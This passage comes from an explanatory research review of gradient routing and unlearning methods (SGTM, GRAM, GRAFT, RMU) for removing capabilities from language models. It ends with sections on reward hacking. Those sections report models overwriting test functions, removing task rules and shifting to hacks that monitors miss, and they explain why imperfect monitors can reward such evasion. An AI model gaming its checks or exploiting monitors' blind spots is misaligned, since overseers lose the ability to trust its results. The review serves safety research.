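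Inoculation alone may not be enough either. When Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a model on fixed examples, their method worked better than training the unwanted adapter first and then freezing it. A frozen adapter can reduce errors, but it cannot absorb any of the later updates.

### Biology in articles about other subjects

The researchers created the label errors in the bilingual experiment. The Wikipedia experiment had errors because the researchers used a classifier's scores to assign each article a single topic. An article about an infection might count as medicine even if much of it was biology. Any biology in the unlabeled articles could then update the whole network.

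An ideal method would let a model learn the medicine in such an article without learning the biology. The weak filter keeps the article, so the model learns both, while the strict filter discards it and the model learns neither. SGTM came closer to the ideal, because its model performed worse than both filtered models on biology and between them on the neighboring subjects.

SGTM also had the higher biology loss when the team compared models with equal losses on the neighboring subjects, so general weakness does not explain the difference. The increase was spread across many biology tokens rather than concentrated in a few extreme failures.

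This is good evidence that SGTM limits what a model learns from imperfectly labeled text, but it is weaker evidence about absorption than the bilingual test. The team could not calculate leakage because nobody knows how much biology the unlabeled articles contained. The practical gain over filtering was also small, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might have been enough in this setting. They expect the difference to matter more for large models, which can learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

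### GRAM with half the labels removed

Roland and colleagues also tested GRAM with missing labels. They trained models with 400 million weights on the same kinds of web text, code and scientific papers as before, but removed the labels from half the data. For unlabeled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules, because there was no label to show which module was relevant. Filtering and the LoRA method treated unlabeled text as general text.

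After the team deleted all the modules, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive domains. Filtering and LoRA were both at 0.85, so they kept far more of the unwanted ability. LoRA did no better than filtering because its base model had already learned from the unlabeled sensitive text before the team froze it and added adapters. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for the other two.

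GRAM's lead is more surprising because its core also updated on about half of the labeled sensitive batches. The core therefore trained on more sensitive text than the filtered model did, yet had less of the ability after the modules were deleted. This fits the idea that active modules reduce what the core learns. But the core might instead have learned the material in a form that works only together with the modules. Deleting them would then hide some knowledge without removing it, and a relearning test could show whether this happened.

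GRAM also needed a different design to perform well in this test. The team reduced each module from 10 percent of an ordinary MLP's size to 1.25 percent, and made the core slightly smaller than an ordinary MLP. Smaller modules may have been necessary because the modules now trained on all unlabeled text, most of it harmless, so deleting larger ones might have removed general knowledge too. If so, a module can be too large as well as too small, and a developer would have to find the right size without knowing what the unlabeled data contains.

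Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. A commenter on the essay worried that earlier layers might learn the unwanted material from gradients passing back through the removable parameters. This could happen in Expand, Route, Ablate, where some layers update normally on forget data. SGTM prevents it for labeled data by blocking updates to all weights outside the removable parameters, but unlabeled data can still update the earlier layers.

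### When label errors follow a pattern

Cloud et al., Shilov et al. and Roland et al. all chose which labels to remove regardless of the text's content. The unlabeled forget data therefore resembled the labeled data, and most facts in one group probably appeared in the other too. This favors absorption, because features learned from the labeled text will also fit the unlabeled text.

Real labelers make more systematic mistakes. A list of English technical terms will miss hazardous documents in other languages, and a classifier trained on scientific papers may overlook the same information in a forum post. Because the missed documents differ from the labeled ones, they may not activate the removable features, and some may contain facts that no labeled document mentions. The rest of the network might learn those facts almost as easily as it would without gradient routing.

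The virology and Wikipedia experiments offer some reassurance, because their labels covered only part of a subject and the removal also affected unlabeled parts. But neither measured how much of the learning from unlabeled text went into weights outside the intended ones. Ward and colleagues used monitors with deliberate blind spots in their reinforcement learning experiments, but a reduced tendency to discover new ways of cheating could also explain the results. Roland and colleagues list label errors that depend on the data among their open questions, and they used complete labels to train their models with up to 5 billion weights. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights after labeling only a random fifth of the cheating examples, but the pretraining tests with randomly missing labels stopped at 400 million weights.

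Researchers could run a decisive experiment by training models with billions of weights on data whose true labels they know. In one run, they would hide labels according to a rule, such as the labels on all virology in one language or on everything about one family of viruses. In a second run, they would hide the same number of labels at random. In both runs, they would measure leakage on the material with hidden labels, using the correction for absurdly low probabilities and a relearning test. If leakage stayed near 1 percent in both, absorption would protect against the mistakes that labelers make. If it rose toward 100 percent when the hidden labels followed a rule, gradient routing would protect against those mistakes no better than a filter using the same labels.

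## Is the capability gone once its parameters are deleted?

When a developer deletes the removable parameters, the model gets worse at the subject they held. The remaining weights may lack the knowledge (removal) or still contain it in a form the model no longer uses (suppression). The difference matters most for downloadable models, because someone with the weights can undo suppression but has to get removed knowledge from another source.

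A model can perform poorly whether a capability is gone or only suppressed. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods for removing hazardous knowledge from finished models. Simply rewording or reformatting the questions raised accuracy on the supposedly removed material, in some cases more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data then restored almost all of the original performance. That data can't have taught the models the missing facts, so most of those facts must still have been in the weights.

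### A switch shared by many facts

A small network shows why training a model to stop answering tends to suppress knowledge. Suppose it stores 100 facts, and its output for fact i is

output = s × wᵢ

The weight wᵢ stores the fact, and s is a switch that all the facts share. Every weight starts at 1, so every output is 1, which represents a correct answer.

A developer trains the network to output 0 for every fact, using the sum of the squared outputs as the loss. The gradient for each wᵢ is 2. The gradient for s is 200, because all 100 facts contribute to it. With a step size of 0.005, one update moves s from 1 to 0 and each wᵢ only from 1 to 0.99. Every output is now 0, so training stops with the facts almost intact.

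If someone then retrains the network on the first fact alone, with a target of 1 and a step size of 0.5, s rises to 0.99. All 100 outputs rise to about 0.98, including those for the 99 facts not in the retraining data.

Suppose the developer had instead set every wᵢ to 0 and left s at 1. The outputs would again all be 0, but the same retraining would restore only the first fact. The two networks behave identically before retraining and both relearn the first fact in one step, so only testing the other 99 facts afterward can distinguish them.

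### How unlearning changes a finished model

Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a finished model unlearning. RMU, the method that scrambles activations on unwanted text, picks one layer and a random direction u. It then trains the model with the loss

loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the layer's activations and h₀ is their values in the original model. The first term pushes the activations for forget data toward a meaningless target of size c. The second term keeps the activations for retain data close to h₀, and α sets the importance of this term.

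RMU usually changes only a small part of the network. When Shilov and colleagues applied it to their Wikipedia model, they trained the MLP weights in three of the 16 layers for 250 steps. The layers after those three now receive a scrambled signal when the model processes biology text, but any biology knowledge in the 13 unchanged layers is still there.

MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on forget data, while a second loss preserves its predictions on retain data. The larger models that Roland and colleagues trained had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so perfectly even predictions would give a loss of about 10.8. A model that had never seen any virology would have a much lower loss, because it could still predict the grammar and ordinary words in a virology paper. An extremely high loss can therefore be a sign of suppression.

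### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A relearning test can measure how many steps a model needs to regain a lost ability. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the step count means little without a baseline. If a model recovers in 100 steps, it may have had the knowledge all along, or 100 steps may be enough to learn it from scratch.

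Under one definition, a model has lost a fact if its weights would not have been predictably different had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model that has lost this fact should have much the same weights, as far as anyone could predict, as if the year had been 1949. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero.

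To test for this, they used facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. They applied unlearning to all of the facts and divided them into five parts. They then retrained the model on four parts, about 628 questions, and tested it on the remaining 157. Any improvement on the held-out questions must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They measured

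recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: RMU, training that raises the loss on the forget data, and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger considered settings that reduced accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5 percent. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Even when they applied RMU strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained subjects to 25 percent, retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the dates.

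The recovery rate makes unlearning look somewhat worse than it is because it includes correct guesses. On questions with four answer choices, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score about 25 percent. If the original model scored 75 percent, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 33 percent, which is still far below 88 percent.

Two of the methods did much better on invented birthdays that the team had taught the model through fine-tuning. Their recovery rates were below 35 percent, roughly chance, while RMU's stayed high. The team suspects that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, a method that works on facts taught through fine-tuning may fail on knowledge from pretraining.

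Deeb and Roger also used freezing to build a model whose knowledge was certain to be hidden rather than removed. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it the birthdays until it answered 98 percent correctly. They then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second, so the weights that had learned the birthdays could not change. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays chosen for unlearning and stayed at 82 percent on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 percent.

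A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than a high rate is that they remain. If a model stored each fact in a different place, retraining it on some facts might not recover the others, even if they were still there. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on one problem helps with others.

### Concepts that returned after pruning

Deleting parts of an ordinary model is closer to what gradient routing does. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studies this kind of deletion in models trained to find names of people, places and organizations in text. The team ranked a model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. They then retrained the model on the same task.

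Deleting parameters from DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, lowered its score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining it for two passes through the training data brought the score back to 0.915. The neurons that responded most to place names were mainly in later layers before the deletion, but more were in earlier layers after retraining. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to similar concepts.

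This is good evidence of relocation, but it doesn't show that the deleted concept had stayed in the weights. The original fine-tuning took only three passes through the data, so the pruned model may have learned the task again. Lo and colleagues did not compare it with a model that had never learned place names. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more damage than deleting those linked to place names, and the model recovered from it more slowly, so the ranking may have missed many of the neurons that mattered most.

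With gradient routing, the developer avoids this search by choosing in advance which weights should learn the capability. But they still have to show that the other weights did not learn it too.

### Copying a model's behavior without its weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes what a model does from what its weights contain. The researchers took a model with the unwanted capability and trained it to match the outputs of an oracle model that lacked it. This did not make the unlearning robust, but when they trained a randomly initialized model to match the same outputs, it resisted relearning.

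The paper turns this into a method called Unlearn-and-Distill. The developer first suppresses a capability with RMU, MaxEnt or a similar method, and then trains a new model of the same design to imitate the suppressed one. For each token, the loss is

sum over possible next tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the probability from the suppressed model and q is the probability from the new one. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly. The new models were significantly more resistant to relearning than models that had only undergone unlearning.

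The network with the shared switch suggests why. A new network whose stored facts all start at 0 already matches a suppressed network that outputs 0, so training does not push it to store anything. The old network starts with the facts in place, so training has to change it to make it output 0.

This also supports the reasoning behind deletion. If a mask keeps the permanent weights from learning a subject, the weights left after deletion will be much like the new network's. But Unlearn-and-Distill requires training a second model, whereas masking happens during the original training run.

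### Relearning after deletion

After deletion and brief retraining, the loss of the virology model that Cloud and colleagues trained was 0.182 above its original value on virology texts and 0.032 above it on general text. These increases mean that, on average, the model gave the correct next token about 17 percent less probability in virology texts and 3 percent less in general text.

The retraining included only 20 steps on two virology texts, so it can't have taught the model much virology. Because it still repaired most of the damage from deletion, that damage must mainly have come from disrupting knowledge that the other weights still held. The damage that remained after retraining is better evidence of removal, but two documents are a weak test. The experiment also had no filtered model of the same size to show how much worse a model without the knowledge would have been.

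Shilov and colleagues ran a longer test with such baselines. They fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything:

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

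The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. The filtered models provide the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from earlier relearning tests. The SGTM model recovered no faster than these models, which is strong evidence that most of its biology knowledge was gone.

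The result is weaker evidence that SGTM removes more than filtering does, because the SGTM model was worse at general text than the filtered models, and a worse model might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss was slightly above the SGTM model's. They used the weak-filter model after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps and the strict-filter model after 8,000.

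SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weak-filter model, and it stayed ahead of the strict-filter model for only about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss initially fell faster than the weak-filter model's, then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially. SGTM's initial advantage over the weak filter was the main reason to prefer SGTM when labels are imperfect, but much of that advantage seems to have been easy to undo.

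Gradient routing has not always beaten RMU in such tests. In the forest-story experiment, the Expand, Route, Ablate procedure only matched RMU, possibly because it masks only some layers. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

### Retraining the modular models

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, adapters and MaxEnt. They fine-tuned their small story models for 75 steps, using 128 stories from each removed topic. The table gives the compute ratios on removed topics, where 1 means that a model performs as well as one trained on everything:

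| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The filtered models had never seen these topics, yet retraining closed 41 percent of the gap between them and the complete model, so some recovery is normal even without hidden knowledge. GRAM recovered about as much, while retraining undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The adapter model looks best partly because it was weaker in general.

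The same pattern appeared in the models with 800 million weights. For each removed domain, the team retrained the models on about half a million tokens, or 1.3 percent of that domain's training data, for up to 200 passes. GRAM, filtering and the adapters resisted this retraining well, while most of MaxEnt's effect disappeared.

This resistance depends on freezing the shared weights on sensitive text. In the story model, the ratio on removed topics after retraining was 0.97 when the team never froze those weights and 0.78 when they always froze them.

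The protection weakened as the number of modules grew. The ratio after retraining was about 0.71 with 4 sensitive topics and about 0.84 with 20. The ratio on topics the developer wanted to keep stayed near 0.9, so with 20 modules the two ratios differed only slightly.

### Recovery in larger models

Larger models trained with GRAM, filtering or adapters recovered less of the removed ability relative to complete models of the same size. Part of this trend comes from the design of the test, which used the same amount of retraining data at every size, while the original training data grew with the model. Half a million tokens was about 22 percent of each domain's data for the model with 50 million weights, but only 0.2 percent for the one with 5 billion. Roland and colleagues say the recovered ability should fall for this reason. They also expect that an attacker with much more data or computing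 power could partly restore the ability, even in filtered models.

Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, even as the ratio falls. Training the 5-billion-weight model took about 10,000 times as much computing as the smallest one, so even 40 percent of that computing would produce a model far better at virology than the smallest. A better filter or mask can't fully prevent this, because larger models also learn more from the general text that remains.

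### Loss as a measure of dangerous ability

Both teams measured how well their models predict text, which is only an indirect measure of what a person could do with them. Suppose a 1,000-token article contains ten tokens that state its essential facts. If a model's probability for each of those tokens falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its average loss on the article rises by only 0.068, even though a reader would no longer get those facts from the model. The loss could also rise by more than this because the model predicts unfamiliar terms and style less well, while it still predicts the essential facts.

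Token-level analysis ruled out a few extreme failures as the cause of SGTM's higher biology loss. Roland and colleagues also examined individual tokens, using three sentences, one each about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Removing a capability mainly affected technical terms such as "fission" and "viral" and left ordinary words almost unchanged.

But the same pattern appeared with MaxEnt, and retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's effect. Even when token losses show that a model has stopped predicting something, the knowledge may still be in its weights.

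Restoring a deleted module also gives incomplete evidence about whether deletion removed the capability. Roland and colleagues gradually increased the strength of a deleted module from 0 to 1. Performance on its subject rose steadily to about the level of a complete model, while performance on general text hardly changed. This shows that the module contributes a lot to the capability, but not that the rest of the network contains none of it.

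### What deletion cannot reach

Even perfect removal only affects what is in the weights. As with filtered models, a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt. A sufficiently capable model might also work them out from general knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Removing all of it would make a model useless for biology, so a developer has to leave some of it in.

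A reader commenting on an online post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and rediscover missing knowledge. Someone replied that it would, and that the same question applies to filtering. To replace the missing knowledge, a user might have to put millions of tokens of virology into the prompt, which takes a lot of computing. A company that runs the model on its own servers could also monitor those prompts and stop the model before it gives dangerous instructions.

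The argument about monitoring doesn't apply to downloaded models, which run without the company's supervision. The argument about cost depends on how much information is missing. A few facts might fit on one page, and a model that can search the web might find them itself.

A more basic limit is that the remaining weights can still learn the subject from new training data, since nothing in them blocks the gradient. The SGTM model caught up after 92 million tokens of biology, which a well-equipped group could easily collect. Deletion removes the head start that a suppressed model would give such a group, but it doesn't stop the group from teaching the model from scratch.

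That head start can still be valuable because safeguards that leave harmful knowledge in a model can fail without any fine-tuning, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

### A stricter test of removal

The relearning tests of SGTM and GRAM used fresh text from the removed subject, but its facts were not independent of those in the retraining data. An improvement could mean that the model had recovered hidden knowledge or learned something useful from the new text. Combining these tests with Deeb and Roger's method would separate the two explanations.

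Researchers could add several hundred harmless, invented facts to the forget data before pretraining a model with billions of weights. They would train a second model without those facts and apply RMU to a third, complete model. After deleting the removable parameters from the first model, they would retrain all three on half of the facts and test them on the other half. They would need to try several learning rates, because when Deeb and Roger did so with a model hardened against fine-tuning, it became as accurate as a retrained copy of the original. They would also need to increase retraining until even the model trained without the facts stopped improving.

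If the model with deleted parameters did no better on the held-out facts than the filtered model, that would be strong evidence that the facts were gone. If it did better, some of the facts must still be stored in the remaining weights. The researchers could leave some of the facts unlabeled to see whether those were more likely to remain after the deletion.

Experiments with invented facts can't show whether a model has lost a practical skill. To test that, researchers would have to give the retrained models realistic tasks, such as planning a harmless laboratory procedure from the removed subject, and compare their results with those of a model trained on filtered data that has the same general ability.

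## Does the method work on behaviors taught by reward?

A model learns virology or Spanish from fixed text, but a tendency to cheat often comes from reinforcement learning. Deleting parameters can only undo the training that made cheating common; it can't remove the ability to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so restricting its updates also changes which examples it learns from next. Good results on knowledge may therefore not carry over to behaviors taught by reward.

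### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. *Steering RL Training*, an online report on an open test environment, gives an example in which Qwen3-4B earned a reward for solving programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, and a flaw in the environment let the model's own code replace that function. The untrained model tried this in 0.09 percent of its answers. In every training run, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on 79 percent of test problems, for instance by writing a test function that checked nothing.

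An obvious remedy is to have a monitor read each attempt and to lower the reward when it flags a hack. This can backfire because training compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually followed by some rescaling, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a hard problem produces two honest failures, one hack that the monitor detects and one that it misses:

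| | Each honest failure | Detected hack | Missed hack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward without a penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reward with a penalty of 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The penalty raises the missed hack's advantage from 0.5 to 1. Filtering out the flagged attempt also raises it to 0.67, because the average reward falls.

How often this happens depends on what kind of mistakes the monitor makes. If it misses a random 10 percent of all hacks and the penalty equals the full reward, a hack earns only a tenth of the full reward on average. But if the monitor always misses a certain kind of hack, every hack of that kind earns the full reward, and the model can learn to use only that kind.

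In *Steering RL Training*, penalties often worked even when the monitors were inaccurate. One monitor classified only 80 percent of attempts correctly during training, but no run that penalized the attempts it flagged learned to hack. A language model judge was right only about half the time. Penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection because it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of hacks, but they also made the model worse at programming. Filtering out the attempts this judge flagged worked less well, and two of three runs learned to hack.

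In the runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. One model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. That looks like evasion, but the evidence comes from very few runs.

A developer can also add penalties as new hacks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) did this for clinical counseling and creative writing, and found that training could run longer and produced better responses. But this approach can only penalize a hack that already shows in the model's output.

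### The gridworld experiment

Cloud and colleagues first applied gradient routing to this problem in 2024, using a tiny network that moved around a 5-by-5 grid. It was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but the trainer could tell them apart only on some squares. The network could see which squares those were. In ordinary training, the network received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost on one of those squares and +1 for any other finish. It learned to avoid ghosts on those squares and to seek nearby ghosts on the others.

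The routed network had two experts. Finishing at a diamond under observation updated only one of them, finishing at a ghost under observation updated only the other, and unobserved finishes updated the whole network. Cloud and colleagues then used the diamond expert alone. With 5 percent of squares under observation, it performed about as well as the other methods did with 30 percent. They caution that the method requires the remaining expert to behave coherently by itself, which may not happen in larger systems.

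### How GRAFT works

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. Their two-adapter method, mentioned earlier, is called Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT), and its full procedure has five steps:

1. The developer freezes a pretrained model and adds two adapters of equal size, one permanent and one removable. Each consists of a few extra hidden units in every layer and has no effect at first.
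2. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task. A monitor flags some of them as hacks but doesn't change their reward.
3. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters. A flagged attempt updates only the removable one, at double strength.
4. The model also trains with the removable adapter off, preferably on tasks that offer no way to hack. This anchor training updates only the permanent adapter.
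5. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

The model gains nothing extra by evading the monitor. The doubled strength in step 3 helps keep this true. Without the doubling, training would push about half as hard toward a flagged hack as toward an unflagged one, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the group's average reward. Suppose one honest failure earns 0, while one honest solution and two flagged hacks earn 1 each. The ordinary average is 0.75, which gives the failure an advantage of −0.75 and the solution only +0.25, so the permanent adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. The average of the unflagged attempts is 0.5, so GRAFT gives the failure −0.5 and the solution +0.5.

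Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated the two kinds of behavior less well than extra hidden units did. Extra hidden units have their own weights, but two LoRA adapters add their changes to the same table of weights, so an unflagged attempt tends to push both adapters in similar directions.

Despite these steps, an unflagged hack earns its full reward and updates both adapters. GRAFT can therefore succeed only if unflagged hacks are rare or if the removable adapter somehow limits what the permanent one learns from them.

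### An arithmetic task with three ways to cheat

The main reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic task described earlier, which comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model had to combine numbers such as 44, 19 and 35 to reach a target such as 98. It could cheat by replacing the test that checks its solution, removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every replaced test and nothing else.

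A penalty stopped the model from replacing tests, but the model then removed the rule on about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38 percent of attempts while both adapters were on. After deletion, it used a hack of any kind on 1.6 percent of attempts, compared with 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning.

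The model still learned the task. On a version with no way to cheat, it solved 79 percent of problems, up from 60 percent. (The paper's main text reports a gain of 16 points rather than 19.) When Ward and colleagues let every attempt update both adapters and then deleted one, the model did equally well on the task but hacked on about 22 percent of attempts, so deleting an adapter without using the mask did not eliminate the hacking. Anchor training alone taught no hacking but improved the model only slightly.

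These results are averages over eight runs with GRAFT and three with each alternative, so they don't depend on a single lucky run. However, the hacks that the monitor couldn't detect never became common, even before deletion. The experiment shows that GRAFT can avoid driving a model toward such hacks, but it didn't test what happens when a model produces many of them.

### Six tasks for a small model

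Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights, on six simple tasks. In one, the model answers questions such as what color a banana is. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" if the question is about color. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

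With penalties or filtering, the models still hacked, almost entirely in undetectable ways. GRAFT brought both detectable and undetectable hacking close to zero. It also improved the models at their tasks, though often by less than a penalty did. In some of these tasks, the model produced undetected hacks throughout training, so the results are stronger evidence than the arithmetic experiment that the permanent adapter can avoid learning hacks that regularly appear in training.

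In these tests, however, anchor training used the same tasks and penalized flagged hacks, so the permanent adapter received some of the treatment that GRAFT is meant to replace. Anchor training accounted for 128 of the 640 attempts in each update. Without it, performance fell to near zero on two tasks and below the untrained model's on a third.

The team also chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, and did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. The results in *Steering RL Training* suggest that such failures are far from universal.

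GRAFT's results depended on which hacks the monitor could detect. When the team swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks, GRAFT still mostly worked on two tasks, but on an addition task the final model hacked about 60 percent of the time. The monitor could originally detect about four fifths of the untrained model's hacks on that task, so the swap probably left most of them undetected. The large share of undetected hacks can't fully explain the failure, because GRAFT succeeded on the task with the banana question, where about four fifths of the untrained model's hacks were also undetectable.

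Randomly missed hacks were less of a problem. Even when the monitor flagged only 10 percent of the hacks it could recognize, GRAFT often reduced hacking significantly. It led to less hacking than a penalty did at every detection rate tested, but often to worse task performance.

GRAFT deliberately lets a model hack during training, so it can also fail when the model hacks so often that it doesn't learn the task. In a sorting task, the model could earn a reward by copying a list without sorting it. In one version, it tried this on every problem and never produced a sorted list, so training had no correct answers to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it made copying less rewarding.

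### Imitating another model's hacks

The largest experiment trained Qwen3-32B without reward, by having it imitate a fixed set of programming attempts by leading AI models. Half of the attempts contained hacks. Ward and colleagues labeled a random fifth of the hacks, so about 44 percent of the unlabeled examples were hacks. The unlabeled examples updated both adapters.

They tested the result on 99 new tasks with flawed checks. In one version of the test, the prompt explicitly told the model to look for a way to cheat:

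| Method | Hacked when told to |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | about 30% |
| Perfect filtering of every hack | about 30% |
| GRAFT without routing | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT also produced as many correct solutions as perfect filtering. Finding no hacks in 99 tasks is still consistent with a true hack rate as high as about 3 percent, and each model was trained only once.

GRAFT surprisingly did better than filtering out every hack. The original weights were frozen, so deleting the removable adapter can't have reduced the original model's tendency to cheat. The permanent adapter must have counteracted that tendency. The two-weight network, f(x) = (a + b)x, suggests how. Let the output stand for the tendency to hack, and suppose the removable weight b has reached 1 while a is still 0. Training on an honest example, whose target is 0, with a step size of 0.25 then moves b to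 0.5 and a to −0.5. Deleting b leaves an output of −0.5, below the network's starting value of 0. If the same thing happened in Qwen3-32B, GRAFT kept the model from learning to hack and also taught it to avoid hacking.

Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction to hack may be undesirable, since a user might have a legitimate reason to test a system. Without that instruction, nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks than GRAFT. So the experiment shows a clear advantage for GRAFT only when someone asks the model to hack.

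### Why the model might not learn missed hacks

Reduced exploration fits the arithmetic results best, because a model that already earned its reward by replacing the test rarely tried other hacks. This protection would be fragile, since the permanent adapter would lack the other hacks only because they had not come up in training, and the model could still discover them in later training. Reduced exploration also cannot explain the Qwen3-32B experiment, whose examples were fixed, or the small tasks in which missed hacks kept appearing.

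Inoculation and absorption both require the removable adapter to learn something that also applies to missed hacks, and there is some evidence that it does. Ward and colleagues gave the model trained on arithmetic programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, it hacked on 40 percent of them, compared with 12 percent before reinforcement learning. It mostly hacked by writing the expected answers directly into its code, which was not possible in the arithmetic task. Deleting the removable adapter cut the rate to 10 percent.

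But this tendency depended on the prompt format. It persisted with only one of the five prompts that differed more from the training prompts. With the other four, deletion hardly affected hacking and lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. An adapter that detects hacks only in familiar settings may not protect a model trained on many kinds of tasks.

Separating inoculation from absorption is harder. The main evidence that inoculation isn't enough is the earlier comparison with a frozen adapter. That comparison comes from the imitation experiment, which used one run per method.

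### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can work like the removable adapter. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behavior to every training prompt and left it out when testing the model. They trained Qwen-2-7B to imitate programming answers that all cheated by returning the expected result for one visible test. When the training prompts asked for this kind of cheating, the model learned to solve problems correctly more often and cheat less. Two of the four prompts left it better than before training.

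Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that requesting the unwanted behavior in the prompt makes it less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. For example, if the prompt raises the probability of a token in a hack from 0.01 to 0.5, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that token's score shrinks in size from 0.99 to 0.5.

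This predicts that a prompt will work better if it makes the untrained model misbehave more. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Qwen-2-7B was an exception, since the prompts worked even though none of them made it hack before training. Small differences in wording can also affect how well the method works. In a test on flattering agreement with users, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

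The reinforcement learning results conflict. *Countdown-Code* reports that Qwen3-8B hacked almost every time with the inoculation prompt and almost never after it was removed. Ward and colleagues used the same task and model, with the strongest of several prompts, but found that inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it. Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT when hacking was possible on only half of the problems. In *Steering RL Training*, the model rarely hacked in some inoculated runs and almost always hacked in others.

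Inoculation prompting can also leave the behavior dependent on context. Tan and colleagues used it against emergent misalignment, but the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that an inoculated GPT-4.1 misbehaved even under some harmless system prompts.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the prompt with an adapter that they trained on the unwanted behavior, froze during the main training, and then removed. The basic version left fewer and weaker triggers of this kind. It could also suppress things that no prompt could elicit, such as a cipher the model did not yet know. Across nine tests, it strongly suppressed unwanted traits, but the models also learned less of what they were supposed to learn. GRAFT instead trains its removable adapter alongside the permanent one, so the removable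 adapter can keep learning new hacks as the monitor finds them.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering replaces the prompt with a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. During training, the developer adds this vector to the model's activations to push the model toward the unwanted behavior, and stops adding it afterward. For their arithmetic task, Ward and colleagues computed the vector by subtracting the average activations on honest attempts from the average on hacking attempts. Steering reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

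*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on models trained to imitate flattering or made-up answers. Without steering, the models scored 89 to 100 percent for these traits. At the strongest steering setting, they still scored 28 to 95 percent.

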